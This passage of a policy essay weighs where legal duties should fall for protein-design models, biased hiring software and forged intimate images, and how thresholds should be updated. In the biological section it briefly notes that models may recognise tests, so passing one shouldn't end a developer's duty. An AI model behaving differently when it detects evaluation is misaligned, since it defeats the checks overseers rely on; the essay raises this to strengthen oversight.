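The main duty has to attach at the last stage where a few identifiable firms can still act, because nobody can undo an outbreak and no company could pay for a large one. That stage is earlier than the test used above would suggest, since whether anyone dies depends on what happens in a laboratory and afterwards.

Training compute is a reasonable first filter for general-purpose models but a poor one for specialised models. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still place it in the systemic-risk category because of what it can do.

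Lowering the threshold for every model would be a clumsy way to catch models like ESM3, because most of the models it added would have no special ability in biology. At the much lower threshold the EU uses to identify general-purpose models, Epoch AI's count would rise from 33 to at least 201, and another 126 might qualify, according to figures in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. A second trigger for models trained mainly on biological data would add far fewer, perhaps the 50 developers assumed in the table.

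Developers in either group should have to run the attacker-style tests described earlier, and should have to do so before publication if the weights are open. Failing a test should stop an open release, but passing shouldn't end the developer's duty, because models may recognise tests.

Screening by companies that make DNA to order is the best backstop because it works whichever model the attacker used, but it shouldn't replace the duty on developers. The two safeguards are less independent than they look, because a skilled attacker is more likely than a clumsy one to get past both.

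If anyone can already download a model that gives the same help, a domestic duty on developers achieves little, and the government should put most of its effort into screening and other controls on laboratories. If the help comes mainly from small models trained on a few hazardous datasets, the government should move the main duty to the laboratories that produce the data. An outside evaluator could find out whether either condition holds.

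### Bias in hiring

Whether a hiring tool causes harm is determined when an employer uses it, but most employers can't examine the software, and there are too many employers for a regulator to inspect.

Splitting the duty between vendors and employers can save money, as an example with invented prices illustrates. If 20,000 employers each had to buy a $20,000 audit, they would spend $400 million a year. If 200 vendors each paid $100,000 for an audit and each employer spent $1,000 on keeping records, the total would be $40 million. The records would still show what happened at each employer's cut-off.

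A weak downstream rule could also backfire in this kind of market, because employers pay vendors and some will pay more for a fair tool. New York's law sets no minimum ratio, so it isn't a test of this. But a low minimum that applied only to employers could let vendors leave the problem to their customers.

New York's definition of a hiring tool is too narrow because employers can avoid it by saying that a person made the decision. The definition in a Texas bill, HB 1709, was too broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might have needed a risk-management plan just to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. A better definition would cover software that scores, ranks, filters or summarises applicants for a particular employer, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Employers would also need to stop recruiters from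 using a general chatbot for these tasks unless someone had audited it for them.

To get an independent measure, the regulator could test the software with pairs of applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's first name. If the software advanced 30 per cent of the men and 24 per cent of the women, the ratio would be 0.8. With 100 pairs, a gap of that size could easily be chance, but with 2,000 it almost certainly wouldn't be. Few employers could receive 2,000 fake applications without noticing, so this test works best on the vendor's software.

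*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* reports that, from December 2027 at the earliest, the EU will require providers of such systems to state the systems' accuracy. That will help employers compare products, though a tool can be accurate on average and still treat one group badly.

Applicants should keep the right to sue both the vendor and the employer. Requiring the vendor to file a compulsory audit with the regulator would make those lawsuits more useful, because a filed audit would be harder to keep secret than a test commissioned through lawyers. If the records showed that most of the bias came from how employers set their cut-offs, better software would not fix it, and regulators should spend less on vendors' audits and inspect the largest employers directly.

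### Forged intimate images

The removal duty is the natural starting point because most of the damage happens when someone publishes the image. Its weakness is that victims have to find the image first.

Suppose people try to make and publish 10,000 fakes in a year, and victims find half of those that appear. A removal duty alone leaves 5,000 online. If nudification apps make 70 per cent of the fakes, and adding a ban on the apps stops 80 per cent of those, 4,400 are published and 2,200 stay online. If apps make only 20 per cent, 4,200 stay online. These figures are invented, and they assume that people who lose an app don't switch to another tool. Many probably would, so the real benefit would be smaller.

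The ban and the removal duty are unlikely to interfere with each other in the way Laufer and colleagues describe. An app's operator doesn't normally share revenue with the platform where the app's pictures appear, and already had little reason to invest in the victim's safety.

App developers are harder to supervise than the figure of 300 suggests, because a banned app can return under a new name. App stores and payment companies are fewer and stay in business, so a duty on them to drop illegal apps would be easier to enforce. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) reports that the EU's rules on labelling AI-generated content have applied since August 2026, but a label does little for someone whose colleagues have already seen the picture.

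Complaints can't show how many fakes go unreported. A yearly survey of a random sample of people could estimate how many had found one and how often the platform had removed it. Officials could also report test images, made with the consent of the adults shown, to measure how long platforms take to remove them.

Curl and Rozenshtein note that nearly every American state already has a law against forged intimate images, which applies to the person who published the image. If most fakes came from open-weight models on private computers, the app ban would matter much less. The next place to look would be the websites that host models modified to produce such images, since those sites are easier to find than the people who download the models.

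### Writing a rule that can move

All three answers depend on facts that could change within a couple of years. A law should therefore set a date by which the regulator must review it, and specify what happens if the regulator misses that date.

Existing laws are rather weak on updating compute thresholds. The EU lets the Commission change its thresholds as chips and training methods improve, while California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU has no formula for changing its threshold automatically, so the threshold stays the same until the Commission acts.

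A threshold aimed at one dangerous ability could instead fall by a fixed factor each year unless the regulator published reasons to stop the decline. If it began at 10²⁵ FLOP and fell by a factor of three a year, it would reach ESM3's training compute in a little over two years. A threshold meant to catch entirely new abilities should rise over time.

The review also needs a measure of the harm that is independent of what the regulated firms report. Without air measurements, the reports on CFC-11 would have looked perfect. Compute is a weak point here, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical check on whether developers report their training compute accurately, and warns that nobody verifies whether they have disclosed every relevant run. Even accurate reports wouldn't cover dangerous models below the threshold.

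Testing smaller biological models at random could show whether the threshold misses dangerous ones. If 5 per cent of them had a dangerous ability, and the tests could reliably detect it, testing 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The regulator still wouldn't know how many dangerous models the threshold missed. The matched applications and the survey of victims could serve the same purpose in the other two cases.

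Finally, the regulator needs legal power to act on what it finds. The EPA's plan to tighten the sulphur dioxide limit failed in court because the agency lacked that power. An AI law should explicitly allow the regulator to raise or lower a threshold, change what the rule counts, and move a duty to another party. Legislators may not want to delegate such broad power, and courts may not let them. Legislators could limit it by listing in advance which parties might take on a duty, such as app stores and model-hosting websites for forged images, and what evidence would justify each move.

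Firms would also find it hard to obey a duty that moved every six months, and each review gives lobbyists another chance to weaken the rule. A review every two years, with at least six months' notice of any change, seems a reasonable compromise for most duties. For biological weapons, the regulator should be able to act sooner if an outside test finds a serious danger, because the model's weights might already be on thousands of computers by the next review.
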